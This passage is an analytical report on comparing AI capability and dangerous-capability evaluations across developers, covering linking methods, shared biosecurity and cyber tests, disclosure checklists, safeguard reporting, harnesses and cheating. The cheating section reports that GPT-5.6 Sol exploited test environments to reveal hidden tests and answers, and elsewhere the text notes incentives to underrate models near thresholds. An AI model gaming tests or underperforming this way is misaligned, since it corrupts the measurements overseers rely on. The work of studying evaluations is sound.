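| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |

The new model's capability could be anywhere from 1 to 4, or outside that range if the slope is more extreme. A second reference model determines the slope. If it has a known capability of 1 and scores 50%, the slope is 1.

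This second score has its own error, which affects the estimate more when the new model is far beyond both references. If the second reference scored 45% instead of 50%, the estimate for the new model would rise from 2 to 2.5. If the second reference were as capable as the new model, a 5-point error in its score would move the estimate by only about 0.25. Frontier developers will seldom find an open-weight reference that capable. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the open-weight model that was probably the most capable in June 2026 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

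The developer also has to run good references properly. Suppose the first reference would have scored 40% with suitable tools, but it scores 27% because the developer's set-up suits only its own model. The developer would put the test's difficulty at 1 instead of 0.4, and overrate its new model by 0.6. If it put too much effort into the reference compared with the new model, it would underrate the new model. A company that hopes to stay below a threshold has a reason to underrate its model, so outsiders would want to see how it ran the reference.

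### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic already links private tests to public ones. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch's index. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

Anthropic fits all the results together, so the public and private tests share one scale of difficulty. But it describes the connection between them as "sparse", because few evaluations and models overlap. For this reason, Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

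The virology example shows the risk of relying on a single model to connect a set of private tests to the public ones. An error of 0.25 in that model's position shifts every private test in the set by 0.25. Models that Anthropic has tested mainly on its private tests shift too, though their order on those tests stays the same. With 25 independent connections, errors of that size would average out to about 0.05. A fault that affects all the connections alike, such as a harness that suits Claude better than other models, would not average out.

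Anthropic built the index to see whether its models were improving faster than before. This question concerns one company's models over time, so it depends less on the connection. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. The range is wide partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left its score with large error bars. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

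If Anthropic ran a dozen open-weight models on the private tests and published the scores, Epoch could reduce the gap between the two indexes without seeing the tests. The models would have to range widely in capability, so that on every test some of them scored neither near zero nor near the maximum.

### What a single number hides

The equation gives each model a single capability score for all subjects, although some models are better at programming and others at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two numbers accounted for most of the variation between scores. One was close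 to general capability, and Burnham called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

One remedy is to calculate a separate number for each subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions for mathematics and software engineering. They keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate each model's capability only from benchmarks in that subject. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a subject, few enough that the result can still be noisy. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI adds tests that are not in the general index. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen of them and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

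A model can match different peers on different scales. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it fitted one scale for overall capability and another for cybersecurity. Overall, the model was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but in cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was instead relatively weak in cybersecurity. CAISI and the UK's AISI placed it on a cybersecurity scale, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* contrasts its weak results there with its strong general benchmarks. A regulator who estimated Kimi K3's hacking ability from its general score would have overestimated it. The article suggests that the developer may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers. Those answers would include little about attacks because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests.

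A multidimensional version of the equation estimates several abilities at once and gives each benchmark a weight for each ability. A test on writing exploits might depend mostly on programming and a little on scientific knowledge. This version is more realistic but needs much more data. If every model with strong programming scores is also strong in mathematics, the results cannot show which ability a test depends on. The researcher then has to add assumptions, and different assumptions can produce different ability estimates. A developer linking a private test also needs more reference models for each added ability, with strengths in different areas.

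The distances between models on the scale also depend on assumptions, so they are less trustworthy than the models' order. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index with IQ, where the statistical model also determines the size of each step. Ho and colleagues' own checks support this objection. When they replaced the S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line predicted scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.87. Going from 89% to 99% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, but about six times as much on the logistic curve.

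### People on the scale

Epoch's index had no human baseline at launch, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the Rosetta Stone scale by treating groups of them as models. It took human scores from published studies and limited its main analysis to technical and scientific benchmarks.

Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in the relevant field 2.54 and committees of experts 2.97. Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the individual experts, and GPT-5 was between the individual experts and the committees. GPT-5 scored 2.81 in this analysis and 2.65 in Ho and colleagues' table, so scores from two separate fits are not interchangeable.

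The Lab had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get this order. With all 38 included, average people ranked above experts because researchers had tested the two groups on different things. Average people mostly took common-sense tests, such as one on simple physics in pictures, where three volunteers got everything right. These tests are hard for AI models, so passing them counted for a lot in the equation. Experts and skilled generalists mostly took difficult science tests. On one of those, people with or working towards doctorates in other fields scored only 22%.

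Linking works only if tests that are harder for one kind of test-taker are also harder for the others. Epoch AI says its scale reflects how hard tasks are for AI models, and people find different things hard. Reference models could have the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree. If a reference model is unusually bad at virology for its general level, a virology test will look harder than it is, and every model a developer places using that test will look too capable. Using several reference models from different developers would help expose this error.

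The human results are also limited, because most groups had only two to four scores and the studies differed in whom they recruited, how much time they gave people and which tools they allowed. The Lab cautions that a model that reaches expert level on these benchmarks cannot necessarily replace experts at work.

### Time horizons

METR measures difficulty in human working time instead. It finds how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests which of them an AI model can complete. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR uses the same kind of S-shaped curve, but with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty *D*. For a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the curve gives a success rate of 80% on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

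A reader can understand a horizon of two hours without knowing about the other models, but not an index score of 145. A horizon also doesn't change when someone adds a new model to the data. In principle, two developers could use different secret tasks and compare horizons without any reference model, because both horizons are measured in human working time. But the people timed by each developer would have to be similarly fast at the tasks. If one company's engineers take an hour over a task and the other's take two, the second company's model will seem to have twice the horizon for the same performance. Horizons also depend on scoring choices, and METR has published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol.

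The two kinds of scale largely agree about which models are more capable. Ho and colleagues used some of the models that METR had measured to find a formula for converting capability into a time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

The fit had an R² of 0.85. For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours. If a developer's capability estimate on this scale is off by even 0.25, the horizon is off by a factor of 2.5, so a model that can do two-hour tasks might appear able to do five-hour ones.

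The time horizon is the narrower measure, since it covers mainly software tasks. It also takes more work to extend, because people have to do the new tasks to show how long they take. A virologist's working time might be a sensible measure of how hard it is to plan an experiment, but it would be a poor measure of difficulty for laboratory skills that take years to learn and minutes to use.

### General capability and risk

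If one model scores 150 and another scores 140, the scores can help evaluators decide which to examine first, but they don't show which is more dangerous. Epoch says that a highly specialised model can have a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. For example, a company could train a modest model on large amounts of virology data, which would barely change its index score but make it much more useful to someone making a pathogen.

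Equal steps up the scale also don't add equal amounts of risk. Suppose a would-be attacker is stuck on a single laboratory procedure. A model that scores 140 might help him no more than one that scores 130, while a model that scores 145 might give him the help he needs. After that, a model that improved only at mathematics would score higher without making him more dangerous. A scale built from dangerous-capability suites would track risk more closely, but it would still leave out propensity and safeguards.

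CAISI reported GLM-5.2's safeguards separately from its capabilities. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions but none of the ten exploit-building tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The overall scale puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a closed model, even though users can remove GLM-5.2's refusals.

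## Which dangerous-capability tests developers share

Tests of dangerous capabilities would make a better scale for comparing risk than general benchmarks, but results can be linked across developers only if they run some of the same tests. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed the tests that eight companies had described in their safety reports. Six tests, or families of tests, appeared for at least two companies.

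| Test | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI (Grok 4) | Access to the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Single-answer version | Text-only version | Restricted |
| LAB-Bench, laboratory biology | Some parts | One part, rewritten | Three parts | – | Mostly public |
| WMDP, weapons-related knowledge | – | – | Biology, chemistry | Biology, chemistry, hacking | Public |
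| Cybench, hacking challenges | Yes | – | – | Yes | Public |
| Irregular's hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | – | – | Private |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | Hard subset | 477 tasks | – | – | Public |

Only the virology test appears for all four companies, and they used different versions of it. The other four companies on the institute's list (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) named no tests of this kind. Meta wrote that experts had designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 would help attackers build weapons, but gave no details.

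The companies' tests overlap least on autonomy, which here mostly means a model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both used SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI no longer lists it among its five tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-6 Astra. The two companies still test similar skills. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had one task on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, and another on training a language model. OpenAI also tests both skills, but it wrote its kernel test for its own hardware, so a rival could not run it even if OpenAI shared the tasks.

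### How the shared tests work

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes an experiment, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio tested 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI treats a score of 31%, roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a sign that a model may have reached OpenAI's High threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

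Under the strict marking, a question with five statements has 32 possible sets of answers, so a guess is right about 3% of the time. If the model only has to pick the one correct answer out of five, a guess is right 20% of the time. OpenAI used this easier format in its report on o3, where o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that when SecureBio tested both models with the strict marking, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had therefore hidden a real improvement, and OpenAI has since switched to the strict one.

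TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test, lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The site chose this test because Anthropic had described it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The scores of 44% for o3, 48% for Opus 4.5 and 56% for Astra are hard to compare across companies because Astra's score depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI's figure for Astra, 55.78%, counts refusals as wrong answers. Counting them as right gives 63.11%, which means that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give Astra about 60%. Astra's lead over Opus 4.5 is therefore between 8 and 15 points, before accounting for how Anthropic treated refusals.

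ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, has a similar problem. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. Google used the original multiple-choice version, on which experts scored 79%, according to METR's template for companies behind the frontier. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model has to write its own answer, and tested 19 scientists with PhDs on them. The 80th-percentile score among the scientists was 54%, and Astra scored 41.36%. Another developer's model that scored 60% on the multiple-choice version would be well below the experts' 79% and might well be worse than Astra, despite its higher score.

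WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is easier to run the same way everywhere. The chemistry part has about 400 multiple-choice questions. Its designers chose questions close enough to dangerous knowledge to be informative, but harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. However, WMDP tests what a model knows, and a would-be attacker may instead be held up by a lack of practical skills. It also has no expert baseline, so Reed and colleagues had to take expert scores from a separate study.

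Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles come from four competitions. The human baseline is the time the fastest team took to solve each puzzle in the original competition. *Cybench*, an independent summary of Anthropic's results, reports that the company runs only 35 of the puzzles because of infrastructure limits. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them on average at the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved them all. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its best models, according to *Section 3*, the same site's summary of the company's Mythos Preview card. Anthropic also runs CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real open-source software.

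### Private tests for the highest thresholds

For OpenAI's High threshold in biology, two of the four tests that it ran on GPT-6 Astra come from the shared virology test and ProtocolQA. The other two are private, and OpenAI is thinking of retiring both because models may have outgrown them. For the Critical threshold, all four of the current tests rely on data or evaluations from OpenAI's partners:

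- Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a test about the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy. The model sees 5,000 variants with measurements of how well they package, and predicts the measurements for another 1,100.
- For a human protein called SHP2, the model sees how about half of 411 mutations affect the protein and predicts the effects of the rest.
- An academic laboratory supplied unpublished measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of 35 mammals. The model predicts the measurements that OpenAI held back.
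- The last test follows bacteria-infecting viruses and small rings of DNA as they evolve together for 30 days. The model predicts which mutations will appear next.

Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on all four tests. Using unpublished data makes sense because a model cannot have seen the answers in training. But unlike the virology test, these tests have no measured expert scores. OpenAI set the thresholds for three of them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes these thresholds as preliminary. The shared biology tests therefore cover the lower threshold, which leading models have passed. A comparison would now matter most at the upper threshold, which depends on tests that other developers cannot run.

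OpenAI has moved towards public tests in cybersecurity, running four on Astra alongside two internal ones. But readers still have to check how OpenAI ran each test before comparing scores. For ExploitBench, it used an updated scoring rule to match the public leaderboard more closely. For SEC-bench Pro, it replaced the public grader, which was failing to trace some flaws to the right source files. The new grader is probably better, but another developer that used the public one would get a score on a different scale.

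Irregular, a security company, tests models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular is well placed to publish the same comparison across companies, but it would have to run the models at about the same time. It reports the flaws they find to the software's makers, and once those flaws are fixed, the test becomes harder for later models.

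### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

If two developers report scores on the virology test, a reader needs to know which version each used, what happened to refusals and which tools the model had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of such details. Its authors, from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere, consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that follows it discloses six kinds of information about each chemical or biological benchmark:

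1. what threat the test is relevant to, which results would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer;
2. how many questions there are, how the graders mark them and how anyone checked the marking;
3. the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on and the methods of elicitation;
4. the average or best score, the uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions;
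5. how people performed and who they were, or another point of comparison;
6. what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind and whether anyone disagreed.

Some details could help an attacker. The developer can leave these out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

STREAM assesses only how well a developer describes a test, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough account of a poor test. The first version also doesn't cover trials with human participants or attempts to break safeguards.

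Reed and colleagues used the checklist to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored each item separately, and then all three settled the disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

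OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to its best-described test, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google 5 of 19. A developer that copied the best practice from all three reports would have at least partly met 16 of the 23. For example, Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology scores, while the other two gave the scores of human experts. On six tests, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, they found that the model beat the experts on three of these tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Readers of Google's report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of experts.

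None of the reports met the remaining seven items. No company gave an example question, described its elicitation in full or said what results would have proved its conclusions wrong. The missing elicitation details hinder comparisons between developers most, because readers cannot check whether each company tried equally hard to draw out its model's capabilities. Example questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic described one private test only as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps towards making them, which could mean anything from recalling facts to planning an attack.

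All three assessors had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed, so low marks on some items are unsurprising. But the assessors picked some of the most detailed reports available at the time. Other companies had published too little to assess, or nothing. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra now includes some of what STREAM asks for, such as the number of questions in the virology test, how it was marked, the number of experts and a separate score that allows for refusals.

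### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish two sets of results, one from a version of the model that refuses nothing and one from the protected version. Together they give four possible cases, which call for different decisions:

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
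|---|---|---|
| **Lacks the dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even as a download | Probably safe for now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| **Has the dangerous capability** | Possibly safe behind a controlled service, if the developer protects the parameters from theft | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

With only one set of results, a reader knows the row or the column and has to guess the other.

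Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024, using the chemistry part of WMDP. They had no unprotected versions of the models, so they estimated capability from the multiple-choice questions, which the models rarely refuse. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests for help, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o knew similar amounts of chemistry, answering 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but o1 complied with only 10% to 15% of the dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 55% and 45% of the questions correctly, and complied about as rarely as o1.

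If 60% is the highest acceptable score, GPT-4o is in the worst of the four cases and o1 could be acceptable behind a controlled service. If the limit is 80%, all four models lack the dangerous capability. Bowen and colleagues used these limits only as illustrations. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is about two answers, but the gap between o1 and GPT-4o is large enough to be meaningful despite the small sample. A capability test alone would not have shown that gap.

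Developers have good reason to test both whether a model can help someone build a weapon and whether it refuses to. One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so refusals hardly matter if the model can't help. Bowen and colleagues reply that the developer will need working refusals for a later model, and that weak ones now are a useful warning. A simpler reason to run both tests, when comparing developers, is that one company might otherwise publish only capability results and another only refusal results.

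OpenAI's results for two of its models show how badly this can mislead. OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, both with standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a setting with looser safeguards for vetted defenders.

| | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |

If the two models had come from different companies, and Sol's developer had published only the right-hand column and Astra's only the left, Sol would appear to create exploits 90% of the time and Astra 2.4%. Yet Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's challenges. If each company had published the other column, the figures would be 5% for Sol and 92% for Astra. Within either column, the models differ by less than 3 percentage points.

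Daybreak Blue still has safeguards. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks under the same setting, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests. "Reduced safeguards" can therefore mean quite different things at different companies. Bowen and colleagues found Anthropic's older term "low-refusal" similarly vague because it did not specify how often the model refused.

How refusals are scored can also decide whether a model passes a threshold. In one of OpenAI's private biology tests, the experts' most common answers are right 80% of the time. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% if refusals count as successes. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice. A rival model that refused nothing and scored 75% would look more capable than Astra by the lower figure but less capable by the higher one.

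The best remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained without refusals. OpenAI does this for its Critical tests, but the two versions can differ in skill as well as willingness. On the SHP2 test, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On the coronavirus test, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. OpenAI reported the results of both versions, and other developers could do the same. A helpful-only version is also worth stealing, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge, so the developer has to guard it closely.

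### Cyber ranges at the UK institute

When one outside body tests models from several developers, it can use the same tasks, tools and scoring for all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company, and the full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By May, the institute had reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

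This comparison is much fairer than comparing two companies' own reports. But ten runs per model are too few to show which model is better. If both models were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. The results do show that models from two companies could complete the whole attack without human help.

The institute has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, a better-defended network with no planted way in. AISI gives the model only the goal of taking control of the research part of a fictional company's network. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests.

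Both Astra models always succeeded, but they differed in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A developer or institute that reports time and cost alongside success can keep using a range to compare models for longer.

The range was easier to attack than a real company's network in some respects. It had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. All models faced the same weaknesses, so the comparison between them is sounder than any conclusion about real networks. But if AISI corrects the router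 settings before it tests another company's model, that model will face a harder range than Astra did.

So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test others. It also changed its testing conditions this year. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of its evaluations took action against real people, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around the beginning of October with tighter controls on internet access. An agent that can look things up online has an advantage over one that can't, so results from the spring and winter may not be comparable, even on the same range.

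### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

The US institute, CAISI, uses the same approach to compare models across countries. Its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 put the Chinese models on the same scale as American ones. CAISI reported GLM-5.2's safeguards separately, so readers get both kinds of evidence that Bowen and colleagues want.

CAISI can run these open-weight models without filters, but it needs the developer's help to do the same with closed American ones. If it tests an open model without filters and a closed one with them, the closed model will look less capable on the tasks its filters block.

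As an American government body, CAISI also has an interest in how American models compare with Chinese ones. It chose its tests before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, which is some protection against picking tests that favour American companies. A similar result from a Chinese organisation would be better evidence.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, launched a public platform in 2025 that monitors models from 15 developers, including American and Chinese companies. The platform covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, Concordia gives a model a capability score, based on tests of dangerous skills and knowledge, and a safety score, based on tests of, for example, whether it refuses harmful requests. It combines the two scores into a risk index, which is higher for more capable models and lower for safer ones.

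Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index among all models had risen over the previous year by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Indices stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, rose and then fell in three areas for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and rose sharply in loss of control for xAI's Grok. On a test of 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. This result fits CAISI's later finding that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Because the two organisations are in rival countries, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

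Concordia also found weak safeguards across the industry. On one set of harmful biology requests, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. On another set, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores.

The index's ranking of models depends on how much weight the safety score gets. For example, a simple rule could define risk as capability multiplied by the share of protection that is missing. With invented scores, a model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90% has a risk of 80 × 0.1 = 8. A weaker model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 75% has a risk of 40 × 0.25 = 10, so it ranks as more dangerous.

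If skilled attackers can get past half of each model's protection, the stronger model's effective safety falls to 45% and its risk rises to 44. The weaker model's effective safety falls to 37.5%, which gives a risk of 25. The stronger model is now the riskier of the two, though neither model's test scores have changed. The first calculation may be about right for casual misuse and the second for a determined group, so a single index cannot measure the risk from both.

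Concordia also has a measure that doesn't require choosing a weight. It identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these were reasoning models. The measure cannot rank the two models in the example, because one is more capable and the other is less safe, but that is appropriate when nobody has said which attackers matter.

A 38% rise in the index for biology also does not mean 38% more expected deaths, or even 38% more useful help. The capability scores depend on Concordia's set-up too. Its top score on Cybench was 40%, while Anthropic reported 89% for Opus 4.5. That model was newer, released in November 2025, and Anthropic left out five of the puzzles, but these differences probably explain only part of the gap. If Concordia gets less out of every model than its developer does, it may rank the models correctly but understate all their capabilities.

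The weight given to safety scores matters most for models that anyone can download. Concordia found that open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones, except in biology, where their safety scores were lower. Those scores describe the models as released, and a model's score should not count once an attacker has trained away its refusals. In the example, the weaker model's risk would rise from 10 to 40 if it were open-weight, five times that of the stronger model behind a well-protected service.

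## When the same score does not mean the same thing

Concordia's best Cybench score was less than half the one Anthropic reported, partly because Anthropic's model was newer. But testers can also get very different scores from the same model. The best-measured examples of this come from tests of programming, mathematics and puzzles, where researchers can publish questions and transcripts without helping anyone build a weapon. Tests of dangerous capabilities can have the same faults, and a fault that lowers a model's score on a virology test makes the model look safer than it is.

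### How a harness changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests every company's models with the same standard harness. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that Astra scored at most 62.7% with this harness. Astra scored up to 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which let it use the features OpenAI had designed for managing long conversations.

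OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol reasons privately before each move, but the standard harness discarded this reasoning after each move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the older parts of a conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

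Astra's results also show that the harness can change the apparent effect of other settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra seems to need a lot of reasoning to do well. With the adapter, it hardly needs any.

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the outlet's own launch story did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far ahead of Sol. If the two models had been closer in ability, the mistake could have reversed their order.

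A harness should matter most for tasks with many steps, such as the cyber ranges, where a model may have to remember a password it found hours earlier. It should matter much less for a multiple-choice virology question, which the model can answer in one step.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it gives a consistent comparison between companies. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products, since people use the models that way. OpenAI benefits from this advice because its models score higher with those settings. The argument is still persuasive for risk assessment, because an attacker who pays for a chatbot also gets its memory features.

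The two approaches can rank the same models differently. Here are invented scores on a hacking test:

| | Same simple harness | Best harness found for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 80% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% |

A government that wants to know which model could help a skilled attacker more should look at the second column, where A is ahead. A company that plans to run either model in its own simple software should look at the first, where B is ahead. A's large gap between the columns also means that someone could make A much more dangerous after release just by writing better software for it.

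Scores in the second column are harder to compare fairly. A's developer may have spent six months on its harness and B's only a week, so nobody can be sure that 60% is the best B can do. Developers also have more reason to investigate some low scores than others. OpenAI investigated its ARC-AGI-3 result because it was puzzled that a strong model had done so badly. A low score on a test of weapons-related skills is good news for the developer, which then has less reason to check whether bad settings lowered the score.

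Outside testers can at least check their own software by reproducing a developer's reported score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own coding agent. A much lower score would have suggested a fault in CAIS's set-up. This check works only if the developer's score is reliable.

ARC Prize will now publish labeled results from both the common harness and the tailored one. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would benefit from doing the same, even though it means running every test twice. The common harness shows how models differ under equal conditions, and the tailored one gives a better estimate of what each model can do.

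### Cheating

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, depends heavily on how METR counts cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

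| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

None of these rules is satisfactory. Counting Sol's cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test results from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

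Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A reader who compared the 270-hour figure for Sol with the usual figures for the Claude models would rank Sol ahead of both.

Using the same rule for every model is necessary but may not be enough. METR believes prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. Detection can vary too, because a tester who can't read a model's raw reasoning, as METR could with Sol, might count some cheating as honest success. Testers can fix the loopholes they find, tell every model the same rules, and publish the score under each treatment of cheating.

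Cheating on a hacking test may itself be evidence of the dangerous skill. A model that breaks into the grading software has shown that it can hack, even if it never attempted the assigned task. By contrast, finding the answers to a virology test doesn't show whether a model knows any virology. In both cases, the cheating is evidence of what the model tends to do, so evaluators should report it separately from the capability score.

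### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems. A model gets a description of a bug and has to fix it, and hidden tests check the fix. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

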